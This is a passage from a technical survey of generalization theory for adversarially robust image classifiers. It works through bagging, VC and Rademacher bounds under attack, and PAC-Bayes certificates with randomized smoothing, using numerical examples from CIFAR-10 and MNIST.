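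*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the extra factor with a much simpler method. Bagging draws many random samples from the training set, with replacement, fits a classifier to each and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the majority vote's robust risk after $n$ training examples is at most of order $d/n$, the same rate as in ordinary learning.

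The proof depends on when the attacker chooses. Suppose first that the attacker must decide how to alter each image before the learner draws its sample $S$. Classifying the altered images is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$, and a robust fit $\hat f_S$ has a small average error on it. Next, let the attacker choose the alteration $z$ of each image that fools the largest share of all possible fits. This choice depends on the distribution of fits but not on any particular one, so the attacker can still make it in advance, and the errors are still few. In symbols, the first of these two quantities shrinks as the sample grows, while the second may not:

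$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\Pr_S\big[\hat f_S(z)\neq y\big]\Big],\qquad \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_S\big[\hat f_S(z)\neq y\text{ for some }z\in\mathcal U(x)\big]\Big].$$

The second quantity is the expected robust risk of a single fit, where the attacker chooses an alteration after training. To defeat a vote, the attacker must find one alteration that fools at least half of the members, and the first quantity limits how often that is possible.

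Bagging needs on the order of $d^*$ fits, and Montasser proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. For some classes, a learner that can only request robust fits and makes fewer than $d^*$ requests has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has. With so few fits, every classifier the learner has obtained can give the same label to two inputs whose true labels differ. In ordinary learning, a vote among three fits is enough.

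### Whether votes help real networks

For the mechanism to work in practice, networks fitted to different samples must have different weak spots, because a vote can't correct an error that most of its members share. Early evidence suggests that they may not. In their 2013 paper describing adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate parts of MNIST and found that many images altered to fool one network also fooled the other. Those networks had only ordinary training, so the result may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

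The robustness of network ensembles has also been easy to overestimate. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences, including ensembles, and defeated them all. A fair test of an ensemble needs an attack aimed at its combined vote.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of an image, uses one network to classify each copy and outputs the most common label. It mathematically guarantees that no attack below a certain size can change the answer. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, and it would hold for a badly trained network too. Smoothing looks more like a success for improper learning, but it is no evidence for the theorem's mechanism because its guarantee doesn't depend on separate fits having separate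 weak spots.

The same applies to methods that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it. The combined system lies outside the original hypothesis class, but it contains a second trained model, and any gain may come from what that model has learned about images.

A further difficulty is that a learning rule is improper only relative to a class. A vote among ten networks is itself a network, ten times as large and with a fixed last step. Adversarial training of a network that size is a proper rule for a larger class, and it might do as well as the vote. Crediting the theorem would therefore require an experiment that compares the vote with a single network of the same total size, trained on the same images. The experiment should also measure, for each test image, the largest share of the voters that one alteration can fool. If that share is below half on many images where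 the individual networks fail, the voters are vulnerable to different alterations and the mechanism is working.

Some of the known gains come from proper learners, whose output is still a single network of the original design. Rice and colleagues' network was more robust partway through training than at the end, and dropout made Yang and colleagues' network more robust. Part of the usual shortfall therefore depends on which network in the class training produces, and it can be reduced without voting. This evidence does not show that any gain comes from combining voters with different weak spots.

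### What changes when the perturbation set is finite

The impossibility proof needs a separate altered version of each photograph for every classifier that fails on it, and the number of versions needed grows roughly as $6.75^m$, where $m$ is the number of training images. A stored CIFAR-10 image has at most $k=17^{3072}$ altered versions at a budget of 8/255, so the construction works only up to about $m=4{,}500$. A proper learner can therefore still fail with 4,500 training images, which is strikingly many for a class of VC dimension 1.

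Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, analysed attackers who can choose from at most $k$ possible changes to each input. Their bound on the number of training examples needed grows slightly faster than $k$ times the VC dimension, so it is finite but too large to be useful when $k$ is very large.

A short counting argument in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) replaces $k$ with its logarithm. (Montasser credits Attias and colleagues with a logarithmic bound as well.) Take $n$ photographs with $k$ versions each, $nk$ images in all. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most about $(nk)^d$ ways. Those labels determine on which photographs the attacker succeeds. For the attacker's successes to form every possible pattern, there must be at least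 $2^n$ labellings, so

$$2^n\le (nk)^d,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad n\le d\,\log_2(nk).$$

The VC dimension of the robust losses is therefore at most of order $d\log(dk)$. Since it is finite, uniform convergence holds, and a proper learner that truly minimizes the robust empirical risk will succeed with enough data. For CIFAR-10 the main factor is

$$\ln k=3072\times\ln 17\approx 8{,}704.$$

If the attacker may use unrounded pixel values, stored as 32-bit numbers, the factor is at most about 68,000. So giving the attacker an enormous number of options multiplies the data requirement by a few thousand or tens of thousands. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of order $\log k$. The counting argument may be too pessimistic for images, because it treats the altered versions as an arbitrary list and doesn't use the fact that they are close together.

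### The numbers for a network with 40 million weights

With 50,000 training images and a factor of 8,704, the guarantee could say something only about classes of VC dimension 5 or less, even before any constants. (VC dimension applies to yes-or-no labels, so the question here is whether a picture shows a ship. Montasser and colleagues extend their results to more classes with a related quantity, the graph dimension.)

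The wide residual networks common in adversarial training have around 40 million weights. Their exact VC dimension is hard to determine, but a rough range is enough. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. If a class can produce at least half of all yes-or-no labellings of 50,000 images, Sauer's lemma implies a VC dimension of about 25,000 or more. Multiplying that by 8,704 gives 218 million images, over 4,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the VC dimension is closer to the number of weights, as it is for linear classifiers, the result is about 350 billion images.

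Counting networks gives a better bound than counting perturbations. If each of the 40 million weights takes 32 bits, there are at most $2^{1.28 \text{ billion}}$ networks. A network with a robust risk above 50% has less than an even chance of withstanding attack on each new training image, so its chance of withstanding attack on all $n$ is below $2^{-n}$. With 1,280,000,007 images, the chance that any such network fits the attacked training set is below 1%. The argument works for ten classes and for any perturbation set. It also rules out the strict form of the impossibility theorem for a network of fixed size and precision, since a proper learner succeeds once it has enough data. But the argument needs 25,600 times as many images as CIFAR-10 has, just to guarantee a robust risk of at most 50%.

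Bagging removes the factor of 8,704 and leaves a bound of order $d/n$. This ratio is 800 when $d$ is 40 million and 0.5 when $d$ is 25,000, but the explicit constants in Montasser's proof multiply to more than 10,000, so the bound is vacuous in both cases. The number of voters is also a problem. There are $2^{24{,}576}$ possible CIFAR-10 images, and the dual VC dimension requires a different image for each pattern of answers, so it is at most 24,576. The theorem might then require tens of thousands of adversarially trained networks. Each would have to withstand every allowed change to its training images, whereas PGD checks only the changes it finds.

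The class is therefore learnable, by one network or by a vote, but neither guarantee is informative for 50,000 images. Even without an attacker, the VC bound is of order $d/n$, which is again 800 for a VC dimension of 40 million, so the attacker is not the main reason. Yet ordinary networks label most unaltered test images correctly. Bounds based on the number of weights are vacuous both where networks generalize well and where they do not, which is one reason theorists turned to the size of the weights instead.

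## Bounds based on the size of a network's weights

A network with 40 million weights can compute a very simple function if the weights are small. When all the weights in one layer are close to zero, the output hardly depends on the image, and the network cannot fit random labels with any confidence. Peter Bartlett argued in the 1990s that the size of the weights matters more for generalization than their number, and theorists have since tried to turn this into bounds for deep networks. Most of these bounds limit Rademacher complexity, which measures how well, on average, the best-fitting function in a class matches random labels. The version for robust learning is called adversarial Rademacher complexity.

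Two papers independently introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity in 2018, one by Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh and the other, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, by Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett. Both began with linear classifiers, for which the attacker's best move has a simple formula.

### What an attacker adds to a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a ship and −1 for anything else, so that the answer is correct when $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. An attacker who can change every pixel value by $\epsilon$ moves each one in whichever direction lowers this score. Moving pixel value $i$ lowers the score by $\epsilon|w_i|$, so the worst score is

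$$\min_{x'}\,y\langle w,x'\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

In the coin-tossing game, the new term contributes $-\epsilon\|w\|_1$ times the sum of all the tosses. That sum is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size for $n$ images. A large $\|w\|_1$ improves the match with the tosses when the sum is negative, and a small $\|w\|_1$ is better when it is positive. After dividing by $n$, the new term improves the class's match by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt n$ times the largest $\|w\|_1$ in the class.

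How large that is depends on how one limits the weights. If their absolute values may add up to at most $W$, the extra term is $\epsilon W/\sqrt n$ however many pixels the image has. If the limit applies to the straight-line length of the weight vector, then $\|w\|_1$ can reach $W\sqrt d$ for an image with $d$ pixel values, and the extra term grows with $\sqrt d$. If each weight separately may be as large as $W$, the term grows with $d$ itself. Yin and colleagues cover all these cases in one theorem. For weights with $\|w\|_p\le W$, and $q$ chosen so that $1/p+1/q=1$,

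$$\max\Big\{\mathcal R(\mathcal F),\ c\,\epsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\ \le\ \mathcal R(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \mathcal R(\mathcal F)+\epsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\mathcal R(\mathcal F)$ is the ordinary complexity, $\mathcal R(\tilde{\mathcal F})$ is the adversarial complexity and $c$ is a fixed constant. Khim and Loh had a similar upper bound. The lower bound makes the result convincing because it proves that the growth with dimension is not a by-product of a loose proof.

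For CIFAR-10 the effect is nevertheless small. With weight vectors of length at most 1, 50,000 images and the usual budget of 8/255, the extra term is at most 0.008. A typical CIFAR-10 image, as a vector of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, has a length of about 30, so the ordinary complexity is between 0.09 and 0.13. The attacker therefore adds less than a tenth to the ordinary complexity. More pixels would not change this proportion much, because the length of an image also grows with $\sqrt d$ as long as the pixel values stay in the same range.

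Yin and colleagues tested the dependence on dimension by resizing MNIST images. They replaced each pixel with four pixels of half the value, or merged four pixels into one, which gave images of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels with the same Euclidean length. Linear classifiers trained adversarially on 1,000 of these images had larger robust generalization gaps in higher dimensions, as the theorem suggests. But halving the pixel values while keeping $\epsilon$ fixed also makes the attack stronger relative to the image. For a linear classifier that treats the four copies of a pixel alike, an attack of size $\epsilon$ on the enlarged image has the same effect as an attack of size $2\epsilon$ on the original. The experiment therefore supports the formula, but it isn't evidence that higher-resolution photographs are harder to protect.

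They also penalized the sum of absolute weights during training. The gap shrank for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. A more demanding test would compare this penalty with an equally strong one on the squared weights, which should work less well according to the theory.

### Why depth blocked the method

No comparable formula exists for the worst perturbation of a deep network. Proofs for ordinary deep networks handle one layer at a time. The training images are fixed, so fixing the first layer's weights also fixes its outputs, which are the second layer's inputs. This approach fails under attack because the attacker chooses the perturbation based on the whole network. Changing a weight in the last layer changes the perturbed image, and therefore the input to every layer.

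For several years, researchers avoided this problem by replacing the worst-case loss with one that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh transformed the network into a tree-like function whose loss is always at least as large. Yin and colleagues used a computable upper limit on the loss of networks with one hidden layer. Gao and Wang analysed a one-step gradient attack, but had to assume that the gradient never falls below some value $\kappa$. Their bound becomes infinite as $\kappa$ approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues point out that limiting the complexity of a substitute loss does not limit the robust generalization gap. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri analysed the true worst-case loss in 2020, but only for networks with two layers.

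Xiao and colleagues posted a bound for networks of any depth in 2022 and published a revised version in 2026. It depends on the fact that the worst-case losses of two networks never differ by more than their ordinary losses do at one suitably chosen altered image, which Xiao and colleagues call the intermediate adversarial example. This image only has to lie in the perturbation set, and nobody needs to know where. Suppose network A has a worst-case loss of 0.9 on the ship photograph, which it reaches at an altered image $a$, and network B has a worst-case loss of 0.7 at a different altered image. B's loss at $a$ cannot exceed 0.7. If it is 0.6, the two worst-case losses differ by 0.2, while the losses at $a$ differ by 0.3.

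The rest of the proof goes as follows.

1. Lay a finite grid over the possible weights, fine enough that every network in the class has a close neighbour on the grid.
2. For each training image, compare the worst-case losses of a network and its neighbour at their intermediate adversarial example.
3. Swap the network's layers for the neighbour's one at a time and add up the changes in output. A small change in one layer can grow in proportion to the size of the weights in all the others, so the total involves the product of the layers' sizes.
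4. Count the grid points. A standard formula, Dudley's integral, converts the count into a limit on the complexity.

Earlier proofs placed their grids over each layer's outputs, which change when the attacker alters the input. A grid over the weights stays fixed, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights.

### The value of the bound for CIFAR-10

For attacks in the maximum norm and networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, the bound of Xiao and colleagues is

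$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\ \le\ \frac{48}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt d\,(B+\epsilon)\,\sqrt{N\ln(3l)}\ \frac{\prod_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|_F}{\gamma}.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $l$ the number of layers and $B$ the largest pixel value. The Frobenius norm $\|W_j\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $j$. A training image counts as an error unless the correct class's score under attack exceeds every other class's score by at least the margin $\gamma$. The scale of the scores does not affect the network's decisions, and dividing by $\gamma$ cancels it.

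VGG networks are an older design for image recognition, with layers arranged in a plain sequence. The 19-layer version has about 20 million weights when built for CIFAR-10. The table uses $6.01\times10^{12}$ for the last factor, the smallest value Xiao and colleagues give for an adversarially trained network in a series of runs.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| $48/\sqrt n$, for 50,000 images | 0.21 |
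| $\sqrt d$, for 3,072 pixel values | 55 |
| $B+\epsilon$, for pixel values up to 1 | 1.03 |
| $\sqrt{N\ln(3l)}$, for 20 million weights in 19 layers | 9,000 |
| Product of weight norms divided by margin | $6\times10^{12}$ |
| Bound on the complexity | about $7\times10^{17}$ |

The bound on the robust risk contains twice this number, so it is vacuous. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, reporting that the bounds for their VGG networks exceed a billion.

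Smaller weights would not make the bound useful, because they also shrink the margin. The lead of one class over another is at most $\sqrt2$ times the product of the weight norms times the length of the image, and that length is at most $\sqrt d$. The last factor in the table therefore cannot fall below about 0.013 for any network that classifies even one training image with the required margin. At this value, the complexity term in the risk bound is still about 2,800, and bringing it down to 1 would take about 400 billion training images. After the norms and the margin cancel, what remains is essentially the square root of the ratio of weights to images, so the bound still depends on the number of weights, which it was meant to avoid.

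The table also shows how little the attack matters. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero changes 1.03 to 1 and lowers the bound by 3%.

### Whether larger weights explain the larger gap

Although the bound is vacuous, Xiao and colleagues argue that it ranks networks correctly. They trained 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The adversarially trained networks consistently had a larger product of weight norms than ordinary networks of the same design. They also had smaller margins, which raises the bound further. Both kinds fit their training images completely.

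The four gaps for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 are the centre of their argument.

| Training method | Images | Training error | Test error | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

They split each bound into a part $C$ that depends on the design, the data and the attack, and a part $W$ that depends on the trained weights and the margin. $C$ is larger under attack, and $W$ is larger after adversarial training. So $C_{adv}W_{adv}>C_{std}W_{adv}>C_{std}W_{std}$, which matches the order of the gaps 58.90%, 26.34% and 10.45%. They set aside the gap of 0%, for which the same reasoning would predict more than 10.45%. This is reasonable, since a network that gets every attacked training image wrong cannot do worse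 on test images. But it means that predicting a gap requires knowing how well the network fits the training data as well as its complexity.

The agreement on the other three is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker can leave the image unchanged, so a network's robust test error cannot be lower than its ordinary test error. The adversarially trained network has almost no training error of either kind, so its robust gap had to be at least about as large as its ordinary gap, whether or not the theory is right. Only the comparison of 26.34% with 10.45% could have come out differently.

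The bounds match the relative sizes of the ordinary and robust gaps less well than they match which gap is larger. Xiao and colleagues take $C_{std}$ from an ordinary bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, which has no factor for the network's width, while their own $C_{adv}$ does. With a width of 512, the largest number of channels in a VGG layer, $C_{adv}$ is about 900 times $C_{std}$, ignoring constants, as they do. The measured robust gap is only 2.2 times the ordinary gap. If the ordinary bound instead comes from setting $\epsilon$ to zero in their own theorem, the ratio is 1.03, and an ordinary gap of 26.34% would correspond to a robust gap of about 27%. Neither ratio is near 2.2, and nearly all the difference between 900 and 1.03 comes from the choice of proof for the ordinary bound.

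The difference between 26.34% and 10.45% suggests that the size of the weights matters, but adversarial training also changes many other things about a network. Weight decay offers a more direct test, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. Adding it to adversarial training reduced both the norms and the robust gap. When Xiao and colleagues then raised the decay from 0.001 to 0.009, the norms fell steadily. The gap also narrowed, and was smallest at a decay somewhere between 0.003 and 0.007.

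However, the training error rose over the same range. At a decay of 0.009 the network did no better than guessing, with 90% error on both training and test images and therefore a gap of zero. Part of the narrowing thus came from the network's failure to fit the training data. Xiao and colleagues got the best robust accuracy at a decay of 0.0005, below the whole range in which they studied the shrinking gap. Smaller weights did go with a smaller gap, as predicted, but shrinking the weights further did not make the networks more robust.

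Their CIFAR-100 runs also test how the gap depends on the amount of data. If the weights stay a fixed size, the bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so going from 10,000 to 50,000 training images should divide the gap by about 2.2. For VGG-16, ordinary test error fell from 74% to 37%, a factor of 2, but robust test error fell only from 88% to 81%. If training error was near zero throughout, these figures are also the gaps, and the robust gap shrank far more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The weights may have grown with the data, which would make the bound fall more slowly too. Also, the gap can't exceed 100%, so a gap that starts near 88% gives little evidence of how the bound would behave at larger values.

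### Whether the extra factors come from the attack or from the proof

Xiao and colleagues describe $C_{adv}$, which includes a width factor, as inherent to adversarial training and unavoidable. But the lower bound they prove on the adversarial complexity has no separate factor for width or depth. It is of order $(B+\epsilon)\prod_j M_j/\sqrt n$, where $M_j$ is the limit on the norm of layer $j$. This bound applies to a specially chosen activation function and dataset, so it leaves open whether the true complexity of a VGG network grows with width. Only the product of norms, the image size and $\epsilon$ have been shown to be necessary.

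Three of the same four researchers had earlier reached a different view by another method. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) add random noise to a trained network's weights. If the network tolerates a lot of noise, the training data did not have to fix its weights precisely, and a PAC-Bayes bound on its error is small. They choose the noise so that, with probability at least one half, it changes no robust margin by more than $\gamma/2$, which lets them extend the guarantee from the noisy networks to the original one. The difficulty is again that the worst perturbation changes with the weights, and they overcome it with essentially the same inequality about a shared altered image.

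Their bound on the robust risk minus the training error at margin $\gamma$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,l^2h\ln(lh)\,\Phi+\ln(ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|_2^2\ \sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The formula applies to attacks limited by straight-line distance. In it, $B$ is the largest length of an image, $h$ is the width and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a vector, and it can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm. A layer of width 512 that preserves all lengths has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 22.6. For 19 such layers, the product of the spectral norms is still 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms exceeds $10^{25}$.

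With $\epsilon=0$ this becomes the bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved for ordinary generalization. An earlier robust bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse contained an extra term that grew with the weight norms and, like Gao and Wang's, grew without limit as the smallest gradient approached zero. Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that such mismatches between ordinary and robust bounds are "solely due to mathematical issues" and do not help explain poor robust generalization. That leaves the trained weights and the margin as the likely causes. By the same standard, the width factor in the later $C_{adv}$ is also a mismatch between two proofs. Comparing bounds of the same kind, as the 2023 paper does, seems sounder. Still, the true quantities may differ even when their upper bounds are nearly equal, especially if both bounds are more than a billion times too large.

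They computed both bounds for VGG-19 on three datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary gap | Ordinary bound | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^{4}$ | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^{4}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^{9}$ | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

Every entry fails the number test. The bounds rank the six gaps fairly well, putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order, but a good score is fairly easy to get because harder datasets and adversarial training raise both the bound and the gap. The bounds again do not reflect how much the gaps differ. From ordinary to robust training, the bound grows by a factor of 2.4 on MNIST while the gap grows by 8.6, and by a factor of 49 on CIFAR-100 while the gap grows by 3.3. The robust gap on MNIST and the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 are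 almost equal, yet their bounds differ by a factor of 40,000. Six values on three datasets are too few to settle whether weight norms track the gap among networks trained on the same images. That would require rank correlations over many models.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) addresses the width and depth factors by bounding the difference between the adversarial and ordinary complexities. The worst-case loss on an image is the ordinary loss plus the rise that the attacker can cause, so the two complexities differ by at most the complexity of the rises. This is at most the largest average rise for any network in the class. For a plain fully connected ReLU network, the average rise is at most $\epsilon$ times the product of the layers' norms. Width does not appear in this bound, and depth appears only through the number of norms in the product.

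This bound on the difference between the two complexities has no $1/\sqrt n$ factor. It depends on the attacker's budget, which stays at 8/255 however many images one collects, so more data does not shrink it. It is also vacuous for a class that contains fragile networks. The ordinary VGG-19 network gets every unaltered training image right and every attacked one wrong, so its average rise in error is 100 percentage points, and the bound for any class that includes it is 1. Chu uses a related measure, concave complexity, to bound the ordinary generalization gap without width or depth. This bound does shrink as the sample grows, but in high dimensions only like $n^{-1/d}$. With $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values, going from one image to 50,000 reduces that factor by about a third of one percent.

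In classification experiments on real data, Chu found that the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity did not grow sharply as the depth, the width or the dimension of the data increased. This fits the suspicion that the width factor comes from the proof. These measurements are estimates, because computing either complexity exactly for a deep network would require finding the weights that best match the coin tosses out of all possible weights. The difference between the two complexities may also stay flat while the gap in test error changes.

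### Whether uniform convergence can explain generalization at all

Every Rademacher bound limits the gap for all networks in a class at once. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that perhaps no bound of this kind can explain why deep networks generalize, however cleverly one chooses the class. Their simplest example is a linear classifier.

Each input has a short signal that reveals the label and a long stretch of random noise, say a million numbers. The classifier trains on 1,000 examples, and its weights end up as the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal and noise can be scaled so that the signal contributes 1 to any example's score and a training example's own noise contributes 4, which gives training examples a score of about 5. The noise in a new example is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it contributes only about 0.13 in either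 direction. New examples therefore score close to 1, and the classifier is almost always right.

Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a training set that was exactly as likely to occur as the real one, because the noise is symmetric. But the classifier scores about $1-4=-3$ on each of the reversed examples and gets all of them wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and sample, in which the true error is near 0% and the error on the sample is 100%, so the bound must be close to 1. Restricting the bound to classifiers that training can produce does not help, because training produced this one.

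Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a wide network trained to separate two concentric spheres. On MNIST, they also observed that weight norms grew with the size of the training set, fast enough that several norm-based bounds rose as the data increased. The $1/\sqrt n$ factor in the formulas would suggest the opposite.

Their examples prove that uniform convergence fails for some distributions and training methods, and suggest but do not prove that it fails for photographs. The argument covers only bounds that limit the difference between true error and sample error in both directions, over a class fixed before the sample is drawn. Koehler and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for linear regression on normally distributed data, uniform convergence gives accurate predictions if one considers only predictors that fit the sample perfectly. This restriction excludes the classifier that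 causes the failure, since it does not fit the reversed sample. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy had shown in 2020 that one can sometimes apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained predictor and bound the difference between the two.

Nagarajan and Kolter's objection also has less force against the robust generalization gap than against the ordinary one, because it rules out only uniform bounds that certify a small gap. The robust gap of VGG-19 is 58.90%, so a uniform bound of 65% would be both possible and informative. A complete account would still have to explain why the same design has a gap of only 10.45% after ordinary training, which a method that gives values near 1 in both cases could not do. The bounds computed to date exceed 1 by so much that the objection is not yet what limits them. Non-vacuous bounds do exist for networks with randomly drawn weights, where a bound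 on the average error can replace one that covers every network in the class.

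## Bounds that give a usable number for randomized networks

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first error bounds below 1 for neural networks of practical design. They did this by replacing the network's fixed weights with weights drawn at random from a distribution. The bound covers the average error over these draws, and only on unaltered images. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls the result remarkable, though not yet tight.

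*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an attacker who picks the worst change within a straight-line (l2) distance $R$. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) had already obtained informative bounds, but on a risk averaged over changes sampled from a distribution. This averaged risk is never higher than the robust risk and can be much lower, so an upper bound on it does not limit the risk under the worst change.

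### Noise in the weights and noise in the image

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over the weights. The prior $Q_0$ must not depend on the images used to compute the bound. Training produces the posterior $Q$, and the classifier draws its weights from $Q$. The attacker in this theorem knows which weights the classifier drew.

Xiao, Sun and Luo used random weights only inside their proof, and their product of spectral norms comes from converting the result back to a fixed network. Mustafa and colleagues keep the random weights in the final classifier, so they don't need the product.

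However, random weights make robustness harder to achieve. An attacker with l2 budget $\epsilon$ can lower a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon$ times the length of its weight vector. Adding noise to the weights lengthens the vector on average, so the attacker can lower the score more. Mustafa and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, and they respond by using randomized smoothing, which also adds noise to the image. The procedure for the ship photograph and one draw of the weights is as follows.

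1. Add Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the photograph, classify them all, and take the most common label as the prediction.
2. Classify 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label. Suppose 9,000 do.
3. Convert the count into a lower limit $p$ on the true probability of the label, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Here $p$ is 0.89.
4. Compute the certified radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For $\sigma=0.5$ this is about 0.61.
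5. Count the photograph as correct only if the label is "ship" and the radius is at least $R$. Otherwise count it as an error.

The radius follows from the half-space argument that gave the limits on concentration. Moving the photograph by a distance $r$ moves all its noisy copies by $r$. A half-space loses the most probability from such a shift of all regions with probability $p$, and its probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. This stays above one half while $r$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no attack smaller than this radius can change the majority label.

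The robust loss defined in Step 5 counts every uncertain case as an error, so apart from a small allowance for sampling, it can only overstate the attacker's success. An upper bound on the robust risk requires a loss with this property, which rules out PGD because it can only understate the attacker's success.

### The theorem, with numbers

Let $\hat L(Q)$ be the average robust loss on $n$ training images and $L(Q)$ the true robust risk, both averaged over draws from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

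$$L(Q)\ \le\ \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat L(Q),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)$ measures how far training moved the distribution. The function $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)$ gives the largest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with an observed rate $q$, meaning the largest $p$ for which

$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \le\ c.$$

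The proof is short. The robust loss lies between 0 and 1, and it is at least as large as the attacker's true success for every image and every setting of the weights. The standard PAC-Bayes theorem for ordinary errors therefore applies to it unchanged.

As an illustration, take 15,000 images, a robust loss of 50% on them and a 1% chance of failure.

| Divergence from the starting distribution | Bound on the robust risk |
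|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8% |
| 150 | 57.3% |
| 1,500 | 71.4% |
| 15,000 | 96.5% |

A bound of this form stays below 1 however far the weights move, as long as the observed loss is below 1. A non-vacuous bound is therefore a weak result here, and the 90% error of a constant guess is a better threshold than 1 on CIFAR-10.

The values in the table allow the weights to move only a little. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation $s$ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. In a network with 41 million weights, a divergence of 1,500 lets the typical weight move by less than 1% of $s$.

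The computed certificate also has to allow for the finite number of weight draws. Mustafa and colleagues used 300. If the average loss over these draws is 50%, the average over all of $Q$ could be as high as 59%, before the theorem adds its own margin. The formula for this allowance divides by the number of images in the main text of their paper, but by the number of draws in the appendix. The appendix is correct, because only the draws are random at this step. Using 15,000 images instead of 300 draws would shrink the allowance from about nine points to about one, so if the published curves follow the main text, they are several points too low.

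### What the experiments found

The MNIST network had about 4.8 million weights. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used a VGG-like network with 13 convolutional layers and about 41 million weights. They trained both networks against PGD attacks of l2 size up to 1.0, with image noise of standard deviation 0.5. *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version, plots the bounds for radii from 0 to 1.4. The bounds are non-vacuous on both datasets, and in the 2024 experiments they barely exceeded the share of held-out test images that failed certification.

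The useful range of radii depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the bounds improved for weak attacks but collapsed from a radius of 0.7 upwards. A collapse at about that radius is expected, because the certified radius is only 0.80 even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. Training against stronger attacks made the networks more robust but worsened the bounds at radii below 0.2.

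Networks trained without noise or attacks and smoothed only afterwards did not get reasonable certificates. Unsmoothed networks with fixed weights, even adversarially trained ones, made more errors under PGD than the certified upper bound for the smoothed networks. This comparison favours the unsmoothed networks, because PGD may understate their errors while the certificates overstate those of the smoothed networks.

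Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. Applying the five steps to 15,000 images and 300 draws of the weights requires about 45 billion evaluations of the network.

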